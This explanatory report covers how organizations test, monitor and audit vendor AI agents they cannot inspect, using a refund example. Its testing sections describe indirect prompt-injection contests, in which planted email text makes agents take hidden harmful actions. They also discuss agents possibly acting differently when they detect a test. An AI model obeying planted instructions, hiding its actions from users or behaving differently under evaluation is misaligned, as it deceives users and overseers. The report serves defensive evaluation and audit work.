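# Accountability and control when organizations deploy third-party AI agents they cannot inspect

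## Who builds, sells and deploys an agent, and what each can see

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through tools, such as issuing a refund, editing a customer record or canceling an order. Many organizations license their agents from another company, which hosts the software, can change it while it is in use, and keeps its workings private. The organization that uses the agent is the deployer, and the company that builds or hosts it is the vendor. A deployer can see what it sends to the agent, what comes back, and some of the actions in between. It usually cannot inspect the agent's model, hidden instructions, code or internal records, but it still has to answer to customers, auditors and regulators for what the agent does.

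Suppose a retailer with a $200 limit on refunds puts a vendor's customer-service agent on its website. A customer writes in about a damaged sofa, and the agent refunds $2,000. The retailer can read the chat and find the payment in its accounts, but it can't tell from either why the agent refunded that amount. Perhaps the retailer's own staff worded the limit loosely in the agent's settings, or the customer typed something that led the agent to disregard it. Perhaps the vendor rewrote the agent's instructions that week, or the company that supplies the underlying model released a new version. The retailer can reread its settings and the chat, but it has to ask the vendor about the instructions and the model.

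### How an agent reaches its deployer

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, surveyed 30 widely used products and required an agent to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, act on its surroundings through tools, and cope with loosely specified tasks. In practice, an agent had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer and a choice of tools. The retailer's agent would qualify if it looked up the order, checked the delivery record and issued the refund with nobody directing each step.

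Agents are hardest to notice when they arrive as a new feature in software the organization already licenses. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, lets business users create agents by filling in templates, with no coding. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten practitioners, reports that tools of this kind had let some companies create thousands of agents without adequate governance for that many. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is.

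Other deployers call a hosted agent through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The retailer's website would forward each customer message to the vendor's servers and display or act on the response. A deployer's software, which is often an agent itself, can also contact an outside agent through a shared protocol.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). For example, a company might put an MCP server in front of its order database. The server lists the available tools and describes each one's inputs and outputs. The agent picks a tool, sends the inputs and receives a result. The project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Their specification of July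 28, 2026 puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway between the agent and the tools can route or refuse a call without reading its contents.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another from a different maker. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how a client must prove its identity. The client agent reads the card and sends a message. For longer work, it receives a task number and can follow the task through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". In an example from the project's comparison of A2A with MCP, a customer-service agent passes a complicated billing inquiry to a specialized billing agent. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, and in August 2026 it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports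 more than 150 supporting organizations.

A2A and MCP overlap. Jones and Blount (2026) point out in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that a simple A2A skill can also appear as an MCP tool. A tool that looks ordinary to a deployer may therefore have another company's agent behind it.

A2A's designers intended the remote agent's internals to stay hidden. The 2025 specification (version 0.2.1) lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle, meaning that agents cooperate based on declared capabilities "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The first stable version, from March 2026, kept this assumption. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that the client gets a card, a task number and the task's states, but cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Salesforce, which sells agents, describes this in its explainer *agent2agent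 protocol* as a way to collaborate without exposing proprietary reasoning or architecture.

That is a reasonable commercial bargain, and the principle does not forbid a vendor from disclosing more, but it leaves the deployer with little information for governing the agent. The card is the vendor's description of its product, and Ghumare compares its examples to product copy. In the 2025 specification, the provider chooses the format of the version label, and the field's definition does not tie the label to the underlying model, so the model could change without the label changing. If the retailer's agent passed the sofa complaint to an outside billing agent, the state "completed" would mean only that the task had finished, not that the refund was within policy.

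### The chain of parties

Four parties are involved in the $2,000 refund. The model provider trains the AI model and usually runs it. The vendor builds the agent around that model, adding instructions, tools and memory. The retailer deploys the agent. The affected person bears the result, and is a customer in this case but elsewhere perhaps a patient or a job applicant. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in the European Union's AI Act between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "deployer" for the firm that integrates a model into a service, which is the vendor in the retailer's case. Real supply chains also involve more parties, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds infrastructure companies, data providers and intermediaries.

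One company can hold two of these positions. OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI models, so a retailer using them would depend on both companies but would normally have a contract only with HubSpot. A company can see little of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term it takes from Cobbe and colleagues (2023).

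One example is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message to steer the model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organization in the chain can add its own instructions and can see only those. The retailer's instruction about the $200 limit may sit beside a vendor's instruction to keep customers satisfied, and the retailer would not know that the two conflict.

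For a hosted agent whose model comes from a separate company, the usual division looks like this, though contracts and product settings can shift it:

| | Model provider | Vendor | Deployer | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Sees and changes it | Chooses it, but sees only its inputs and outputs | Sometimes picks from a list; cannot inspect it | Sees and changes nothing |
| **Hidden instructions** | Writes its own; receives the vendor's with each request | Writes its own; cannot see the model provider's | Writes its own; cannot see those of the other two | Sees none |
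| **Code** | Controls the code that runs the model | Controls the agent's code | Sees none, unless the vendor publishes it | Sees none |
| **Tools** | Receives tool descriptions and results that pass through the model | Builds the connections and sets what the agent can call | Grants or withholds access to its own systems; sees requests that reach them | Sees the effects, such as a payment |
| **Logs** | Holds records of requests to the model | Holds the fullest record of each run | Sees what the vendor shares, plus its own systems' records | Has the conversation |
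| **Version** | Releases and retires model versions | Picks the model version and updates the agent | Sees a label or a notice, if the vendor supplies one | Sees none |

Deployers can see much more of the logs in some products than in others. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of the agent's actions in 10 of the 30 products they studied. For many of the enterprise agents, public documents left it unclear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

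Companies further up the chain can't see everything either. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. In the sofa case, the model provider has no reason to know that the retailer has a refund limit. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with an enterprise builder such as HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform and the business user. Neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

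The chain can also grow after the contract is signed. In interviews by Elsayed and Jones, one practitioner worried that a third-party agent could reach a fourth or fifth party through MCP without authorization.

### What vendors disclose

A deployer that cannot inspect an agent may try to read about it instead, and the AI Agent Index is the most systematic check of how much information is available. The index (Staufer et al.) records 45 fields of information for each of 30 products, or 1,350 entries, as of December 31, 2025. The products are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They did not test the agents.

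Eight of the fields concern safety. They cover built-in guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmark results, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Information was most often missing for enterprise platforms, the kind of product a retailer is most likely to buy, at 66% of entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information on third-party testing.

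Only four products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Other vendors often point to the model provider's safety documents, which cover only part of what a deployer buys. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that behaviors critical to safety emerge from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, "not just the underlying model". A model that passes its provider's tests can still grant a $2,000 refund if the vendor has connected it to a payment tool with no refund limit.

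Nearly all the agents depended on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A price rise, an outage or a drop in safety in one family could therefore affect many agents at once, and a deployer that switches vendors may still get the same model. The concentration also lets evaluators focus on a handful of models. Nine of the agents, all enterprise products, let customers choose between model providers. Twenty supported MCP, and six, again all enterprise platforms, supported A2A. Twenty-three were fully closed source, and the developers of the other seven published the code of the agent's framework.

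These figures measure disclosure, and a vendor may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they located no public information and "None" when they confirmed that nothing existed. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four of 30 offered substantive comments, so many of the "None found" entries rest on public searches alone. A vendor may also show a paying customer more than it shows the public, under a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, for instance, disclosed that an outside firm had run penetration tests (attempts to break in) but published neither the method nor the results, though a large customer could ask for the report.

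The sample also excludes agents built for a single domain, so a company in the retailer's position could not use it to learn about products that only handle customer service.

### Answering for an action without being able to stop it

Control is the ability to prevent or stop an action, while accountability is having to answer for it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which questions and judges the actor and can impose consequences. *Computer Says No* (2021), drawing on a review by Wieringa, emphasizes an "obligation to explain and justify" what one has done. For the $2,000 refund, the retailer is the actor, and the forum might be its finance director or its auditor. If the agent had instead refused a legally required refund, the forum might be a regulator or a court. In this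 relation, an actor can be accountable even for an event it could not have prevented.

It is still reasonable to hold the retailer accountable, because it chose the agent, put it in front of customers and keeps the savings. Elsayed and Jones report that regulators prefer to hold the deployer responsible rather than the model vendor, but that practitioners find it hard to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions.

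*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the party that must manage a risk may not know of it. Suppliers withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know it has created a risk. Or the risk may appear only in use, when several suppliers' components interact. The sofa refund could easily have come from an interaction among three choices that the companies could each defend: a new model version that follows the wording of instructions a little differently, vendor instructions that favor settling complaints in one conversation, and a payment tool that accepts any amount.

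The same paper proposes dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed to the risk, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the user's responsibility. This is fair in principle but difficult to carry out, because someone first has to establish what each company did from records held by several companies. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that accountability loses its basis in evidence when agents delegate decisions across commercial APIs. The argument is conceptual, without data from agents in use, but it closely fits the retailer's position with an outside billing agent.

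The ability to stop an agent also varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four that could run autonomously, including HubSpot's and IBM's, had no documented stop option. On some enterprise platforms, the customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. HubSpot's product requires human approval of actions by default, but agents triggered automatically, such as by a change to a record, can run in the background without approval. A retailer using such an agent might not discover the overpayment until it reconciled its accounts.

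A retailer can sometimes control an agent without being able to inspect it. If refunds pass through the retailer's own payment system, that system can reject any amount over $200, regardless of why the agent requested it. Executives seem to want this kind of limit. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical. A cap in the payment system would have kept the $2,000 in the retailer's account, but the agent could still have promised it to the customer in the chat.

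## Testing an agent's behavior from the outside

A deployer that can't inspect an agent can still give it work and watch what it does. In an acceptance test, the deployer runs the agent on prepared cases, compares its actions with the organization's written policy, and lets it serve customers only if the results meet a standard chosen in advance. Rerunning the same cases later can reveal that the vendor has changed the agent.

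### How an acceptance test works

Testing starts with turning the policy into cases that somebody can check. A rule like "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" can be checked almost as written, but "Treat loyal customers generously" can't, because two employees could read the same chat and disagree about whether the agent complied. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts and argues that an organization can't meaningfully measure compliance until it has defined what the agent may do and when its behavior counts as harmful.

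*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts each requirement on a "rule card", a format that a deployer could copy. A card names the source of the rule, the situations it applies to, the behavior it requires, the evidence to look for in the record of the run, and the criterion for a pass. For the refund limit, the card might require a manager's approval time-stamped before the payment. To write the card, the retailer would also have to settle questions that its policy may have left open, such as whether two $150 refunds on one order break the limit.

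Each card then needs several test cases, including some where the agent should approve the request. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, mixes tasks the agent must refuse with tasks it must carry out correctly. If every case called for a refusal, an agent that turned down every refund would get a perfect score on the $200 limit.

The agent should do all this in a copy of the real environment, where a $2,000 refund pays out no real money. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the usual parts: tools, a database behind them, the written policy, and a set of tasks, each with a customer scenario, a starting state for the database and the expected behavior. The retailer would need test versions of its order and payment systems, filled with invented customers and reset before every run. It would also need the vendor to connect the agent with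 the same version and settings that will later serve customers.

Testing a customer-service agent requires someone to play the customer. Benchmarks usually give this job to a second language model, which is cheap, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. A retailer could have its own staff play some of the customers and check whether the results differ from those with simulated customers.

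Scoring has to cover what the agent did as well as what it said. An agent could tell a customer that it has refunded $200 while sending $2,000, and the chat would look fine. The simplest check compares the final database with what it should contain, but this can also miss a breach. In an example from Yu and colleagues, two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorized bank transaction. The bank wants written confirmation, and a US regulation requires the bank to tell the customer this and give the address to send it to. Only one agent gives the customer this information, but the final records are identical.

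To catch the other agent, the tester has to read the conversation and the sequence of tool calls. Software can check amounts, permissions and the order of events. Deciding whether the agent made a misleading promise takes judgment, either from a person or from another language model whose verdicts a person spot-checks. The tester can do all this without seeing the agent's internals, because its calls to the order and payment systems arrive at the retailer's own test servers.

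The retailer should run each case several times, since an agent can handle a request correctly in one run and fail on the same request in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures typical of customer service: giving incorrect information, violating policies, failing to complete transactions and misunderstanding what the customer wants.

Some of the test inputs should be hostile. A customer might pretend to be a manager, or an outsider might plant instructions in an email or product review that the agent reads while working. Security researchers call the second attack indirect prompt injection.

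### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent passes all *n* runs. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Breaches in 10,000 actions at that rate |
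|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. An agent with that failure rate would have about one chance in 20 of passing all 300 runs. If the agent fails once in the 300 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate, by the same standard, rises to about 1.6%. If the vendor then fixes the fault, the organization can't count the other 299 runs as a clean result, because the repaired agent is a new version and needs its own test.

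An average compliance rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. An agent that complies 95% of the time on every case has a pass^8 of only about 66% (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Another agent could have the same 95% average but a pass^8 of 95%, if it always passes 95 cases out of 100 and always fails the other five. The second agent is easier to manage because the retailer can identify the five cases and send them to a person.

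The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty cases run ten times each make 300 runs but cover only 30 situations, so they give the retailer little evidence about how the agent would handle other situations. The rule also assumes that the cases resemble the agent's real work, in kind and in proportion. If one customer in five pays with a gift card and no test case involves one, even 3,000 runs without a failure give no upper bound on how often the agent mishandles gift cards.

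Attackers look for requests that make the agent fail, learn from each refusal, and reuse whatever works, so their requests are not a random sample of ordinary traffic. An agent that fails once in 1,000 ordinary conversations may fail most of the time once somebody has found the right wording. Test reports should therefore list results from hostile inputs separately, since averaging them with results from ordinary inputs would produce a number that describes neither.

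### How well agents follow written policy

Most public tests of policy-following derive from τ-bench. Yao and colleagues developed it at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. They gave each agent a written policy, a set of tools and a customer played by a language model, then compared the final database with the correct one. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the scores don't show how current agents perform.

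The design is still in use, and some of its faults remain. *J-tau* (2026) reports that, even after revisions, τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve or that lack a single correct answer, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. A deployer that writes its own cases can make the same mistakes, so an employee should work through each case by hand before using it to test the agent.

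*CXBench*, from October 2026, shows how much a check of the final database can miss. Yu and colleagues wrote 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and drew 53 rule cards from regulatory texts. They ran seven models on the tasks, for 840 runs in all. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of the runs but also followed the required process in only 13.8%, so four out of five apparently successful runs broke at least one rule. The ranking of the models also changed when process was counted. These results occurred even though the software, not the agent, submitted each final request, and only after the simulated customer had confirmed the details.

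The 13.8% is not an estimate of how often agents in real banks break the law. One failed item, however minor, failed the whole run. Software engineers, rather than lawyers, reviewed the rule cards, and the researchers say that a failed check doesn't establish a legal violation. The 840 runs gave each of the seven models about one try at each of the 120 tasks, which is too few to measure consistency. The gap between the two percentages is still a strong warning for deployers. A retailer that checked only whether the right refund went out could approve an agent that routinely skips steps the retailer's policy requires.

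*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent evidence on hostile inputs, from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, and of the British and American government AI institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent email, and text planted in a marketing message tells the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it.

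Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the retailer's does. The rate for those agents was 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

These rates are hard to apply to a real deployment. The participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the participants varied greatly in skill, and the attempt count includes many early tries that they never submitted for judging, so a determined expert might do much better than the average. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be more or less resistant to these attacks.

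Even at the lowest rate, 0.5% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one successful attack. When the organizers reran a sample of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that also produced widespread policy violations. A retailer can use hostile testing to find weaknesses, but a week of testing without a successful attack doesn't prove that the agent is secure.

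### Detecting an unannounced change

An acceptance test covers only the version tested. A contract may require the vendor to give notice of changes, but a vendor can't report a change it doesn't know about. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

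The most direct safeguard is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it on a schedule. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Test Before You Deploy*. The deployer writes down what the software must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It sorts the test cases by type of risk, so that improvement in one area can't hide a decline in another. An update that fails in any category must be reviewed before the deployer adopts it. For instance, the retailer could require a perfect score on payment approvals but accept 95% on the tone of its messages.

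Chishti and colleagues' own trial was small and manual, with 25 coding prompts and three to five runs of each. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 had written passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect a silent change, but with so few runs it could equally have been chance. If the vendor of a hosted agent updates its servers for everyone at once, the deployer cannot hold back the update. The deployer can only detect the change quickly and then restrict the agent or switch it off.

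Small declines take many runs to detect. Suppose the retailer wants to notice a fall in compliance from 98% to 95%, which would raise the number of breaches in 10,000 actions from 200 to 500. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each period is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585

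where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A slightly more exact version gives 588, so the retailer should plan on roughly 590 runs before the suspected change and 590 after. A fall from 98% to 90% would take only about 140 in each period. A weekly check with 50 cases will therefore catch a collapse and miss most gradual declines. If the retailer tests every week at the 5% level, it should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

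Comparing outputs statistically can take much less work, because the tester looks for any difference in the answers without judging whether they comply. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that works on one API at two dates. The tester sends the same prompts on both dates and collects several answers to each. If nothing has changed, answers from different dates should resemble each other as closely as answers from the same date do. The method measures this resemblance position by position through the text, then shuffles the date labels many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an altered model was 77%.

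Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduced the cost further. When a tester sets a model's randomness to the minimum, the model nearly always begins its answer to a given input with the same word. For a few inputs, two words are almost equally likely to come first, and the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the two clearly more likely. The researchers found such inputs for 53 API endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) and sent them daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. One change matched the public log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other seven were not directly confirmed in this way. Hourly monitoring by this method would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

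A related method uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models whose weights are public, where a user might expect the most stability. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they could not share details, though one of those, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method has limited reach because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities.

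A deployer often can't use these methods itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers of hosted services typically see a fixed interface and control neither the prompts nor the sampling settings. The vendor adds its instructions, the order data and perhaps the date to the retailer's message before it reaches the model, and a change in any of these could set off an alarm. The vendor can more easily monitor its model provider, and the retailer can ask to see the results. An alarm also doesn't show whether compliance rose or fell, so it is best used as a trigger for rerunning the compliance cases.

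### Checking which model is running

The same statistics can test whether an API runs the model its provider advertises. A provider has a motive to substitute a smaller or compressed model because it costs less to run. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 endpoints produced a different distribution of answers. Compression, a watermark or a faulty setting could also explain a difference, so the result doesn't show that 11 providers cheated, though a customer might want to know about any of these causes.

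Unofficial resellers appear to be a worse risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 45.8% failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. These services operate outside official channels, so the findings can't be generalized to established vendors, but they give a deployer a reason to ask where its vendor buys access to the model.

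An organization can't reliably find out which model an agent runs on by asking it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models gave reliable answers about their own size or compression less than 5% of the time, and that a hidden instruction could often make one model identify itself as another. They also trained software to distinguish the answers of original models from those of compressed versions, but it did no better than chance. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

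Newer methods have narrowed that gap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, after allowing for ordinary differences in settings. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that swapped the model on one request in ten, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, which was an earlier release of the same model. The method also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it cannot check GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families behind most commercial agents.

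*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the tools it chooses, which makes the method more relevant to agents. The researchers offer the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. In the main experiment, 20 such situations with 50 tries each were enough to tell apart all 630 pairs of different models. Providers often add hidden instructions to a model. When only these instructions changed and the model stayed the same, the method raised a false alarm in one of 15 trials, compared with ten for the method from Gao and colleagues.

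It can check closed models too, as long as the tester has a trusted source for comparison, such as the developer's official API. A provider could still escape detection by using the real model for about half of the requests. Wang and colleagues also warn that a mismatch isn't proof of substitution, because other settings can affect the choice of tools. They tested access to models, not finished agents. The retailer could try something similar only if the vendor let it connect its own tools.

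### What outside tests cannot show

Most test budgets are too small to detect rare failures. To bring the upper bound on the breach rate down to one in 10,000 actions, the retailer would need 30,000 runs without a breach, and it would have to repeat them after each significant update. A failure rate also gives a $210 refund the same weight as a $50,000 one. It makes sense to aim a large share of the test cases at the most expensive mistakes, and to set a hard limit in the payment system for those that testing misses.

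An agent may also behave differently in a test than in use. An acceptance test uses invented customers and a database that resets itself, and a model might infer from these that its actions will have no consequences or that it is being graded. Realistic data makes this less likely, but the retailer cannot confirm from outside how the model interpreted its situation.

The provider can also cause the difference. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognize well-known test questions, answer those with the genuine model, and use a cheaper one for everything else. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some test questions private and replacing them often. A retailer could go further and send some of its test cases through the live website from ordinary-looking accounts.

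Finally, Jenkins and colleagues note that agents can behave differently when working with other agents than when working alone. If the retailer's agent passes difficult complaints to an outside billing agent, a test with a stand-in for the billing agent won't show how the two behave together. Testing the real pair would help until either company changed its agent.

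## Audits, certificates and technical proof of what is running

A deployer that can't inspect an agent can rely on an auditor. The auditor may read the vendor's hidden instructions, code and logs under a confidentiality agreement, then give customers its conclusions without revealing the secrets. Certificates present the results of such reviews to many customers in a standard form. A newer technique, hardware attestation, uses a protected processor to produce signed evidence of which software is running.

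### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets it examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the company built and runs the system, such as documentation, source code and internal test results. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it.

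An auditor who can only query a system can find failures but can't rule them out, just like a deployer running an acceptance test. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately. If the retailer's agent refuses a $2,000 refund, the auditor can't tell whether the model followed the policy or a separate filter blocked the request. If it was the filter, the agent might approve the same refund once the vendor changes the filter.

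An auditor can use internal documents and logs to explain a failure. After the sofa refund, they could read the instructions in force that day, check when the vendor last edited them, and follow the agent's tool calls in the log. Casper and colleagues add that knowing a company's own test results helps an auditor choose tests the company hasn't run. Documents can be out of date, so the auditor still has to compare them with the running system.

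An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, which is often more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether harmful abilities return after the developer tried to remove them. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can only supply examples of the model's behavior, but finding no trace of the user's politics in its internal state would be stronger evidence that it won't tailor its answers in this way. The researchers acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

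For a customer-service agent, the instructions, tool code and logs usually matter more than the model's weights. An auditor who wants to examine the weights will usually need consent from both the vendor and the model provider.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least queries to the system. Queries show how the actual system behaves, and they carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor who only read documents could approve an agent that the vendor had since replaced. Treating queries as the minimum is compatible with the case for deeper access, because queries alone could miss an instruction that takes effect once a month.

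Access has improved little since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI companies had the same access as ordinary users. The research group METR was one of a few exceptions. It reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

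Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors query several versions of a system and see limited internal information over a few weeks or months, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The second adds internal documents, log samples and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. The top two would require continuous access and several million dollars a year, and the researchers did not yet consider them feasible. These estimates are very uncertain and apply to companies that build the most capable models. An audit of one refund agent should cost less, but probably still more than a single retailer would pay.

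Companies often object that auditors could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room at the company's offices. They argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Brundage and colleagues point to corporate mergers, where separate clean teams examine confidential data. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected processors to keep both the model and the tests private. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

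An audit can protect a vendor's secrets, but the vendor has other reasons to refuse one. An audit could expose poor performance or create legal liability, and Casper and colleagues conclude that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. Existing test results may also stay private. A US court has ruled, for example, that bias tests of the hiring software vendor Workday are privileged.

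### What the main certificates cover

Few deployers will commission their own audit, even if their contract allows one. They are more likely to receive a standard report or certificate that the vendor has paid for. The three that agent vendors most often cite examine different things:

| | SOC 2 (Type 2) | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The vendor's general controls, such as security | The vendor's system for managing AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
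| **Examiner** | An accounting firm | A certification body, normally accredited | AIUC runs the technical tests; an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence |
| **Frequency** | Usually a new report each year | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly checks | A yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter |
| **Who pays** | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| **Tests the agent's behavior?** | No | No | Yes |

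SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 2 report covers whether the vendor's controls worked over a period of months. The retailer might learn from it that only authorized engineers could edit the agent's instructions, but not whether those instructions were good.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from late 2023, requires a company to have policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for managing the risks of AI. In 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set requirements for the certifiers. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a way to ensure competent and rigorous audits, and according to iTeh Standards it includes rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest. A vendor could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still supply an agent that breaks the retailer's refund policy, as long as the vendor had a sound process for finding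 and correcting such errors.

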